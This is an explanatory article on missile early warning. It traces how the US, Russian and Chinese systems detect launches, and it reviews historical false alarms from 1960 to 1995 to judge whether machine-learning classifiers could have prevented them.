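# Would machine learning reduce false alarms in missile early warning?

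## How missile early warning works and what counts as a false alarm

Missile early warning means detecting a missile attack in flight and reporting it to the people who decide on a response. The United States, Russia and China do this with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and with large ground radars, which track the missile once it rises above the horizon. The American system for detecting long-range missiles began with radars alone. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a line of stations in Alaska, Greenland and England, gave commanders about fifteen minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Satellites added in the early 1970s extended the warning to nearly the whole flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), about half an hour.

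Early warning lets bomber crews take off before warheads reach their bases. It also allows launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the warheads arrive. A false alarm is a report of an attack or launch when there is none. A president who believed one could order such a launch and start the war that the system is meant to deter. Some engineers and analysts now propose using machine learning to reduce false alarms. Whether this would work depends partly on where in the warning system the errors arise.

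### From a rocket plume to the president

Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) describes, minute by minute, how the United States would respond to a missile launched from a silo in Russia. Within about a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's plume, which burns for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to several command centres, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at both commands must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America.

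Barbara Marsh's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), described how satellite warnings were processed in the 1980s. The satellite relayed its signal to a ground station, where computers analysed it, showed the result to an operator and generated a message to the command posts. Staff at the command post then checked that the station had really sent the message. A "quick look" report went out after about 30 seconds and flagged a possible launch. Over the next minute and a half, a fuller report added the probable launch point and the direction of flight.

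Inside NORAD's mountain headquarters in Colorado, one team telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether they saw the same thing. Another checked the object against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space. A solar desk reported any activity on the Sun, and an intelligence desk shared what it knew, such as a scheduled Soviet test. People watched every step and could reject the data based on their own experience.

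If the indication was not ruled out, the officers conferred. Marsh described three levels of conference, each involving more senior people. Duty officers at any of four command posts could call a missile display conference to evaluate an indication. If the sensor sites confirmed it, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference, which brought in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers and began protective steps such as readying bombers for take-off. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had called one when Marsh wrote.

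In Blair's timeline, the president hears of the threat between minutes 4 and 9 if confidence is medium or high. STRATCOM's commander then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the response options. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating. At about minute 17, the president gives a decision and proves his or her identity with a code. The order goes out by minute 20, crews authenticate it by minute 22, and American ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. Only the president can give the order, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that it doesn't require the agreement of military advisers or Congress.

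Estimates of how much of this half hour the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes for updates, advice and thought. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two to three minutes at best for weighing options. Marsh estimated 14 to 21 minutes for an ICBM attack. Much of the difference between Marsh and Blair arises because she allowed three to six minutes to carry out a launch order, while Blair allowed about ten. For missiles launched from a submarine near the coast, which would arrive in 9 to 12 minutes, even Marsh estimated that the president would have three minutes at best and none at worst.

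### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The radars provide an independent check on the satellites. Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a hot plume to an infrared detector, but it gives a radar nothing to track thousands of kilometres along the supposed flight path. Similarly, a radar fault produces no heat for the satellites to detect.

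*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists this practice among three checks on false alarms. The others are human analysts, who weigh the data against the international situation, and the conference, which draws in further sources. According to the study, officers correctly recognised every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

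Chambers and colleagues write that signals must satisfy the two-sensor criterion before officers treat them as a viable threat, yet on Blair's schedule the president is on the line before the radars could have detected anything. Marsh's description may reconcile the two accounts. In her account, NORAD's commander would go ahead with the conferences while waiting for the radars, and would report low confidence if they had not yet confirmed the attack. On that reading, the second sensor determines how much confidence the commander reports, but not whether the president gets a call.

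Requiring sensors to agree can also make the system miss real events. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley in War on the Rocks, describes this problem in the American network that detects nuclear explosions from space. Each added sensor raises the chance of catching a real event if sensors may report independently, but that chance falls if the ground software waits for several to agree. Nuño and Standley write that insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome".

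### Detection, discrimination and notification

STRATCOM issued Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual on the missile warning system, in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018 in response to a freedom of information request. Peter Hayes went through the manual point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), written for the Nautilus Institute, which he directs. He cautions that later instructions may have superseded it and that much of the equipment has probably changed, but he considers the basic design still relevant.

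STRATCOM divides warning into three roles:

- **Detection** means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against background noise, such as the aurora or solar glare, and against the known satellites.
- **Discrimination** means working out, from features such as the location and direction of flight, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests.
- **Notification** means sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice.

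Each role can fail in a different way. Mistaking sunlight for a plume is a failure of detection. Discrimination fails when a crew correctly detects a benign launch but judges it hostile. A benign launch is a real rocket or missile launch that is not an attack, such as a satellite launch, a test or a research rocket. Notification fails when an operator sends a message by mistake. To guard against this last error, STRATCOM required crews on the network that warns forces overseas to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a message went out. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis or in wartime, so the safeguard could be weakest when an erroneous message would do the most harm.

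STRATCOM also acknowledges in the manual that each role has an "anomalous report rate" tied to how well the crew can perform it. Commanders can adjust the relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A crew can lower its rate only by accepting a higher risk of missing something.

American commanders make this trade-off differently for different users. They demand timely, accurate and unambiguous information when warning of an attack on North America. For troops within range of missiles with short flight times, they follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and openly accepts more false event reports. The same satellites and the same main ground station supply both services, so a false alarm figure for "the US early warning satellites" means little without knowing which service it describes. Hayes doubts the stricter standard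 because real information is normally degraded, and calls planning around unambiguous information likely "often misleading if not delusional".

### Four things that people call a false alarm

Writers on the subject use "false alarm" for events at four different stages of this chain.

The lowest level of false alarm is a raw detection, a single signal that a sensor picks up from something other than a missile. Software joins detections into tracks, and it creates a false track when it wrongly joins a series of them into the path of a missile. Crews or software usually dismiss false tracks before anyone outside the station hears of them. The next level consists of reports that operators release. STRATCOM's manual defines a "false report" as a released missile report of an event that did not happen, or one that did not meet the criteria for release. A report of a real launch therefore also counts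 as false if the operator should not have released it, while a real launch reported twice under two track numbers is recorded as a "double release". The highest level is an alarm that reaches the people who decide on a response.

NORAD's own figures, which Marsh reproduced, show how much depends on the choice of stage.

| Year | Routine missile conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
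|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The number of false alarms in these seven years ranges from six to 17,796, depending on which events are counted. Marsh counted six. She excluded the routine conferences because NORAD resolved those events by its usual procedures and did not label them false alarms. The middle column, which counts conferences on possible threats, is the most contested. Linn Sennott and a co-author named Crissey, whose work Marsh reviewed, treated these conferences as false alarms and built a model in which their growing number raised the chance of accidental war. Marsh objected that the number had grown because new, more sensitive sensors needed calibration, the Soviet Union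 was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

Even the figures in the right-hand column are not comparable across years. Marsh reports that after 1980 NORAD's commander would probably halt the process if the sensor site detected nothing, so an event that led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 might not have led to one in 1983. Errors can also enter at the higher stages. In the six cases from 1978 to 1980, the sensor sites' displays showed no launch and the errors entered further up, so a count of false detections or false tracks for those days would have missed them.

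None of the three columns covers raw detections or false tracks, and newer figures are scarce at every stage. Hayes found no current public data on how many events American crews detect and dismiss each day. He cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, the main ground station, but those are real missiles. A contractor who reports halving the number of false tracks has therefore not yet shown any effect on threat assessment conferences.

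### How to measure a detector

In an invented example, a satellite views 100 real launches and 10,000 glints, which are mirror-like reflections of sunlight from cloud, ice or water, in one month. The system uses a fixed threshold, a rule set by an engineer that reports a detection when a measured quantity, here brightness, exceeds a stated level. The rule reports 98 of the launches and 50 of the glints.

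The detection probability is the share of real events that a system reports, here 98 per cent. The false alarm rate can be given as a number per month, here 50, or as a share of harmless events, here 0.5 per cent. If the next month brings twice as many glints and the rule performs just as well, the monthly number doubles but the share stays the same. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a real event. Of the 148 reports, 50 are false as reports of launches, but if all 100 launches were tests or satellite launches, all 148 are false as warnings of attack.

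If the engineer now raises the level, the rule reports only 5 glints, but it also reports only 90 launches. Marsh described the same trade-off for the whole warning system: reducing the chance of missing an attack raises the chance of reporting one that isn't happening, and vice versa. This holds when someone only moves a single level up or down, but better information can reduce one error without increasing the other.

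A learned classifier is a program whose rule for sorting signals is fitted to labelled examples. Given thousands of past signals, each marked as launch or glint, the fitted rule might use the fact that plumes brighten steadily and move while glints flash and fade. The program might then correctly report 98 launches and mistake only 10 glints for launches. It would still produce a score for each signal, and somebody would still have to choose the score at which it reports a launch. Engineers plot the results of all such choices as an ROC curve. Working systems combine many hand-set rules, so the real margin between them and a learned classifier could be much smaller than in this example, or absent.

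### Russian and Chinese warning

Russia uses the same two kinds of sensor but has far fewer working satellites. The *Early warning* page of the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, where the analyst Pavel Podvig tracks those forces, lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four could in principle watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. In *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good shape* (2025), Podvig had inferred from orbital data that perhaps one still worked. A few days later, in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he acknowledged that he might have reached that conclusion too quickly.

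He reasons that a gap in orbital corrections proves less for the newer satellites than for the older Soviet design, Oko. Oko looked for missiles against the background of space and had to hold its position precisely, while its successor apparently looks down at the Earth and has more freedom in its orbit. Looking down also matters for false alarms because it puts more clutter behind the target, meaning unwanted signals from clouds, terrain and other sources that resemble a missile. Oko still produced the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Podvig lists working warning radars at eleven sites in Russia and Belarus. If few satellites work, Russian officers must rely more on those radars, which detect a missile later.

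Most of what outsiders know about China's early warning comes from the Pentagon. According to its 2025 report on the Chinese military, as summarised by Andrew Erickson (2025), China's infrared satellites can detect an incoming ICBM in about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which is close to the American pace. Large radars can then probably corroborate the satellite data and alert a command authority in time for what the Pentagon calls an early-warning counterstrike, China's version of launch under attack. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) adds that China probably launched two more of these infrared satellites in 2024 and early 2025. There is no public information on how Chinese officers weigh a satellite report that the radars do not support, or how often they have had to. The open literature contains no Russian or Chinese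 equivalent of the NORAD table.

### The claim and the reply

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) sets out the advocates' current case. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Similar programs could compare a suspicious signal with the infrared signatures of past launches, combine it with data from other sensors, and detect malfunctioning sensors. Critics answer that the remaining errors would be rarer but worse. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) warn that a machine-learning system can fail abruptly in situations its training did not cover, and that real examples are so scarce in this field that developers must simulate some of them. They add that nobody may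 be able to establish why the system gave a particular result, and that decision-makers may still trust it too much. Agahi shares some of this concern, noting that a program that recognises a launch may lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. Critics also argue that machine learning could weaken dual phenomenology. Marsh's estimate of how well that practice protects against accidental war assumed that false alarms on satellites and on radars occur independently. If one model, or several models trained on the same data, interpreted signals from both, the same error could affect both.

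## Which past false alarms a better classifier could have prevented

A classifier sorts signals, so it can prevent only false alarms that began with a wrongly sorted signal. Five serious false alarms have enough public evidence to trace their causes. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, a sensor detected something real (the Moon, probably sunlight, and a research rocket) and the system classified it as missiles. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose in computers at NORAD's headquarters, so even a perfect classifier on every satellite and radar would not have prevented those alarms.

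### The Moon and the Sun

On 5 October 1960, the new BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its stated certainty was 99.9 per cent, according to David Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). In fact, the Moon had risen directly in line with one of the radar's beams, as *BMEWS*, a history of the radars on the Radomes website, explains.

An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, compared with about 0.03 seconds for an echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away. By the time the Moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent many more pulses. If its computer matches the echo to the most recent pulse, it calculates that the Moon is only a few thousand kilometres away. This is probably what happened at Thule.

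Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers ready on runways and a telephone call that got Holmes, an engineer on the radar project, out of bed in New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) states that officers quickly understood that the report was false, but does not give how many minutes this took.

A classifier trained on many moonrises would have learned to reject echoes from the Moon, but the radar had only just entered service and had recorded few of them. Engineers also had a simpler way to reject these echoes, because astronomers can predict exactly where the Moon will be.

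The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the Oko satellites, which the Soviet Union had brought into its command system that year. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the geometry. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. It reported one launch, then four more. When the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, pointed straight at the Sun. Forden and colleagues infer that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and that more reports followed as different clouds did the same.

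This is a guess, but later Soviet behaviour supports it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a second satellite over the Atlantic so that it could always see the American missile fields from two angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because he did not believe anyone would start a war with five missiles. He had little to check it against, because Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning and so could not confirm or refute the satellite's report during the first half of an ICBM's flight. The warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers seem to have called Petrov to ask for more information.

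Of the five incidents, this one fits the advocates' claim best, since the error was in the satellite's data and a program misclassified them. Training data is again the difficulty, because the alignment of Sun, cloud and satellite occurs only near the equinox and the designers had not expected it, so they may have had no labelled examples. Because a cloud does not climb like a missile, a classifier that had learned how real plumes move could still have rejected the glint.

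### Real rockets and falling debris

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. On radar, it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

Forden and colleagues worked out why. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below it but coasted up into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at a similar point. Forden and colleagues think programmers had almost certainly set the radar computers to sound an alarm when these features appeared.

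The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high on that route could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. Their satellites covered the American ICBM fields and detected no launches there, but could not cover the oceans from which Tridents might be launched. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) says that President Boris Yeltsin later reported activating his mobile nuclear command system in response to the launch.

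The Russian radars correctly detected a rocket launch, but the type of rocket was misidentified. Scientists had fired many rockets from Andøya, but not usually in this configuration, so this one would have differed from the launches a classifier had been trained on. The classifier might also have learned to treat anything rising from near the island as harmless, which would have been dangerous if a submarine had ever fired a missile from the same waters.

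Two American alarms from the same period as the NORAD computer failures also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and an impact point. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The other came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that the possible impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

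Both alarms led to threat assessment conferences. Marsh's statement that no sensor site showed a launch in any of the six cases cannot be right for these two, because the Mount Hebo radar produced the false report and the Kuril missiles were real. Classification errors therefore caused more of the American false alarms than her account suggests.

### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed an all-out Soviet attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs. The pattern was unmistakable, according to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After about six minutes, satellite data failed to confirm the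 attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

The attack was a simulation. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape, and Forden and colleagues repeat a version of this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. Staff were using software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulated data passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. The General Accounting Office's audit for Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), also found that test data had entered the live system by accident. NORAD responded by setting up a separate test centre for $16 million.

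The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 1979. Kimball's essay, revised in 2020 after new documents came out, dates it to 3 June 1980 but gives the cause of the 1979 alarm. The June date looks more likely because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the fault behind it produced numbers such as 200 and 2,000.

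Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June alarm for the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), SAC's display first showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles too.

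Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. No sensor had detected anything, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The alert continued until the last conference closed, about half an hour after the first false display, according to the times in Victor Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a Pentagon talking paper.

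NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack returned. Investigators traced it to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's messages into their final form. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish as the cause of the chip's failure. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

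Opinions differ on how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### Whether software could have caught the equipment faults

Agahi argues that machine learning could help detect malfunctioning sensors, and the same idea could extend to NORAD's computers and communications. A program would learn what normal sensor readings and messages look like and flag any changes. In June 1980, it could have flagged the missile counts that jumped from zero to 200 or more and the disagreement among command posts.

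Ordinary programming could detect this too, and NORAD added software that traced each message through the system and checked that the output matched the input. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If any digit has changed in transit, the two results almost always differ. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and gave its staff a display of what the other command posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

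These checks have an advantage over a learned monitor because they don't depend on which messages are usual. A real attack would produce the most unusual traffic the system had ever carried, so a program that held back strange messages might hold back the warning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that systems built on hand-written rules can be very reliable in predictable settings but often do poorly in new ones. Checking whether a message has changed in transit is a very predictable task.

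The 1979 failure would have been harder for a learned monitor to catch, because programmers had designed the simulated data to resemble an attack. The detectable difference was that the data had not come from any sensor, and a rule can also test for that. Keeping the test computers physically separate makes the error almost impossible.

Machine learning could help more before a part fails completely. The talking paper records a smaller version of the June fault on 28 May 1980, when SAC and a reserve command post displayed different numbers of missiles while NORAD's own screens showed none. Software that linked such glitches to a particular circuit might have led engineers to the chip before its failure in June sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. However, NORAD kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. Its spokesmen estimated that a computer or a communications device sent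 false information two or three times a year, which would have produced 20 to 30 examples in ten years, spread over many kinds of equipment. A program trained only on normal operation would not need examples of failure, but it would probably flag many harmless changes, each of which engineers would have to investigate.

A monitoring program would also make the warning system more complex. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, sees the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents in a complex system. He faults officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual. On his view, a monitoring program is one more component that can fail or interact badly with the rest.

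Machine learning could therefore help to maintain warning equipment, but evidence that it can do this does not show that it would make a better classifier of missile signals.

### The cases compared

In the table below, "would probably have helped" means the system misread a sensor signal and engineers would have had similar signals to train on. "Might have helped" means the system misread a signal, but examples were scarce or the signal alone may not have contained enough information to classify it correctly. The table adds the Mount Hebo and Kuril alarms, and one from 21 June 1978, when the Pentagon held a seven-minute conference over a report from a radar in North Dakota. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) attributes that report to a computer mistake in the radar system. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because this radar would have been among the last sensors to detect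 it.

| Date | What the system reported | What was really there | How people found the error, and how fast | A learned classifier on the sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Massive missile attack | The Moon | Quickly, but the exact time is unclear | Might have helped |
| June 1978 | Possible missile threat | Computer mistake in the radar system | NORAD found the mistake within 7 minutes | Unclear |
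| October 1979 | One submarine-launched missile | Rocket body falling from orbit | Time unclear | Would probably have helped |
| November 1979 | All-out attack | Simulated data | Satellites showed nothing; about 6 minutes | Beside the point |
| March 1980 | Missile that might reach North America | Soviet training launch | Time unclear | Might have helped |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Faulty chip | Sensors showed nothing; within minutes | Beside the point |
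| September 1983 | Five ICBMs | Probably sunlight on clouds | Petrov doubted so small an attack; time unclear | Might have helped |
| January 1995 | A Trident missile | Research rocket | Russian leaders tracked it for about 10 minutes | Might have helped |

A better classifier would have been most likely to prevent the Mount Hebo false alarm. Rocket bodies often fall out of orbit, so the radar had probably detected many that the classifier could have learned from. But checking NORAD's catalogue of objects in space might have been enough to prevent it without machine learning.

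### What the official counts measure

Far more events than these eight reached NORAD's duty officers. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on the policy of launching on warning, cites the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, for a total of 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984. More than 5 per cent of them needed a second look.

This total matches NORAD's figures if it counts routine missile display conferences. NORAD recorded 17,796 of those from 1977 to 1983, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, in line with earlier years. The 999 conferences on possible threats in the same seven years equal 5.6 per cent of the routine ones, which also fits.

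A routine conference, however, took place after a sensor report had reached the command posts and did not mean that anyone suspected an attack, so the description "false indications of missile attack" does not fit. Hart and Goldwater state that all 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 followed either a real physical event that the sensors had picked up or a change in the position or set-up of the sensors. Many of the physical events were real launches. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon started a missile display conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch. Others were natural infrared sources that resembled a plume, and a better classifier could remove these. The senators do not say how many conferences had each cause, so the routine totals cannot show how much work a better classifier would have saved.

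Smaller discrepancies affect the other counts:

- **Possible threats:** Hart and Goldwater's figures for the same eighteen months add up to 147 conferences, while The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* gives 148.
- **Threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980:** GAO lists five because it includes the repeat failure of 6 June. A memo written that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the event below that level. The correct number is therefore four, as NORAD and the senators have it.
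- **Threat assessment conferences in 1978:** Odom called the June event the third that year, but NORAD's table shows only two for the whole year. Nothing in the public record settles this.
- **After 1980:** Marsh wrote in March 1985 that no false alarms had occurred since 1980. Later that year, GAO reported that "the false events have not stopped". Both can be true, because Marsh counted only events that led to a threat assessment conference.

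A threat assessment conference is an imperfect sign of danger. In the June 1980 case, every command post already believed the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer called one to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference then caused an alert when the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off under standard procedure.

### How much of the record the claim can reach

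A better classifier could have prevented three of the five best-documented false alarms, or five of eight when the other three cases are included, with one case unclear. The number it would actually have prevented is probably lower. The Thule radar had just entered service, the Oko satellites had only recently joined the Soviet command system, and the Norwegian rocket had an unfamiliar configuration. In each case, the false alarm itself provided the example that a classifier would have needed. Machine learning would have had a better chance of preventing a second alarm of the same kind, but by then engineers could also write a rule, as the Soviet Union did when it changed its software and added a satellite.

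The false alarms that a better classifier could have prevented also tended to be small. Apart from Thule, they involved between one and five missiles, while the two computer failures, in 1979 and 1980, showed hundreds or thousands. A better classifier would have added little in those two cases, because American officers believed their satellites within minutes. Advocates could fairly reply that better sensor data help in principle even against computer failures, since the sensors exposed them. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that in three of the four alarms it covers, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no massive attack.

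These eight cases can't give a reliable percentage because they are too few and are not a random sample. Even if they were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that began with a misread signal would run from about 24 to 91 per cent. Five of them happened between June 1978 and June 1980, largely because Congress investigated that period and the Carter presidential library has released its papers. The details of the 28 May 1980 event were still classified in 2012, and some Russian officials denied as late as 2000 that any false alarm had ever happened.

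The American cases also come from one troubled set of computers. GAO found that NORAD's system had arrived five years late and ran on inadequate computers, which NORAD planned to replace by the late 1980s. If later computers failed less often, misread signals would make up a larger share of false alarms today than in the table, which would strengthen the case for a better classifier.

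## How fixed thresholds detect launches and where they fail

A learned classifier would replace, or more likely join, hand-written rules that already discard most harmless signals. The false alarm rates of these rules on today's satellites are not public, but engineering reports, a patent and physicists' reconstructions describe how the rules work and what kinds of clutter get past them. The problem is not solved, and Li, Yan and colleagues (2020) judge in *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning* that false alarms seriously reduce the effectiveness of infrared warning satellites.

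### Infrared bands that hide sunlight

When the United States began planning warning satellites in the late 1950s, some reviewers feared that clutter from clouds would make the satellites unworkable (Richelson, *Space-Based Early Warning*, 2007). A Pentagon group concluded in 1961 that nobody could predict whether a useful system was possible within ten years. The doubts eased in May 1963, when a test satellite detected Minuteman and Polaris missiles.

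Their worry was reasonable, because reflected sunlight is very bright. Geoffrey Forden, one of the three analysts who reconstructed the Soviet alarm of 1983, explains why in a series of blog posts, Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008). To someone standing 100 metres from a large rocket, the plume would outshine everything else in view, but a satellite's pixel covers a square perhaps 500 metres on a side and adds up all the sunlight reflected from it.

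Satellites can distinguish a rocket from reflected sunlight by observing at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Burning rocket fuel produces water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at these wavelengths. The same gases in the air absorb light at these wavelengths, so little sunlight survives the trip down through the moist lower atmosphere and back up after reflecting off the ground or a low cloud. Light from a rocket that has climbed above most of the water vapour reaches the satellite almost undimmed, so the rocket looks bright against a dark Earth.

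But this delays detection. The satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), which the United States first launched in 1970, cannot detect a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. Forden and colleagues estimate that most ICBMs reach this height about a minute into flight.

Engineers can shorten the delay by moving toward the edge of an absorption band, where the air is less opaque, but this also makes more of the clouds visible. Jeffrey, Albright and colleagues, in *MSTI-3 Background Data-Collection Experiments*, give measurements from a 1991 space shuttle flight. The brightness of the background varied by about 6 per cent of its average in a narrow slice of the spectrum near 4.3 micrometres, and by about 20 per cent in a slice five times as wide.

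The method fails over high clouds because most water vapour lies below them. Sunlight reflected from a cloud top above about six kilometres crosses much less vapour than sunlight reflected from the ground. Such clouds are common, and Jeffrey and colleagues call them the most important source of clutter at 2.7 micrometres.

Glint is rarer and much brighter. It occurs when flat ice crystals float level in a cloud and together reflect sunlight like a mirror. *Impacts of Sun Glint Off Ice Clouds on DSCOVR EPIC Cloud Products* (Várnai, Marshak and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,656 images from a camera 1.5 million kilometres from Earth that records ultraviolet and visible light. Glint mattered only within about 1.5 degrees of the exact mirror angle, where it was sometimes bright enough to saturate the detectors. Over land, the camera's software identifies clouds with fixed brightness thresholds,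 and glint made it report clouds with high confidence more often. Some of these were real clouds too thin to detect otherwise, but glint also made the software overestimate the height and thickness of clouds.

Jeffrey and colleagues expected such mirror points to "overwhelm the signal from any terrestrial target" at the wavelengths that warning satellites use. Even low clouds can be a problem when the Sun, the cloud and the satellite line up. In a later post in the Arms Control Wonk series, Forden compares two images from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to DSP. One was taken with this alignment and the other at local noon. Clouds near the edge of the Earth's disc in the first image were considerably brighter than clouds in the second. The same alignment probably caused the 1983 alarm.

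### From a bright pixel to a missile track

A DSP satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a line of about 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth. According to Forden and colleagues, a digital filter on board removes the slowly varying part of each detector's signal, and the satellite sends to the ground only the signals that remain above a fixed threshold. Software there compares each signal with those from the same square ten seconds earlier and later. A missile usually moves to another square in that time, while most natural sources hardly move.

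Designers consider more than accuracy when they set the threshold. Lawrie and Lomheim (2001), in *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, a study for the US Air Force, list the capacity of the radio link to the ground among the factors that determine it. This limits what machine learning can add later, because programs on the ground cannot recover a signal that the satellite discarded. Russian satellites apparently send nearly everything down, which gives their engineers a detailed record of the background that the American design discards.

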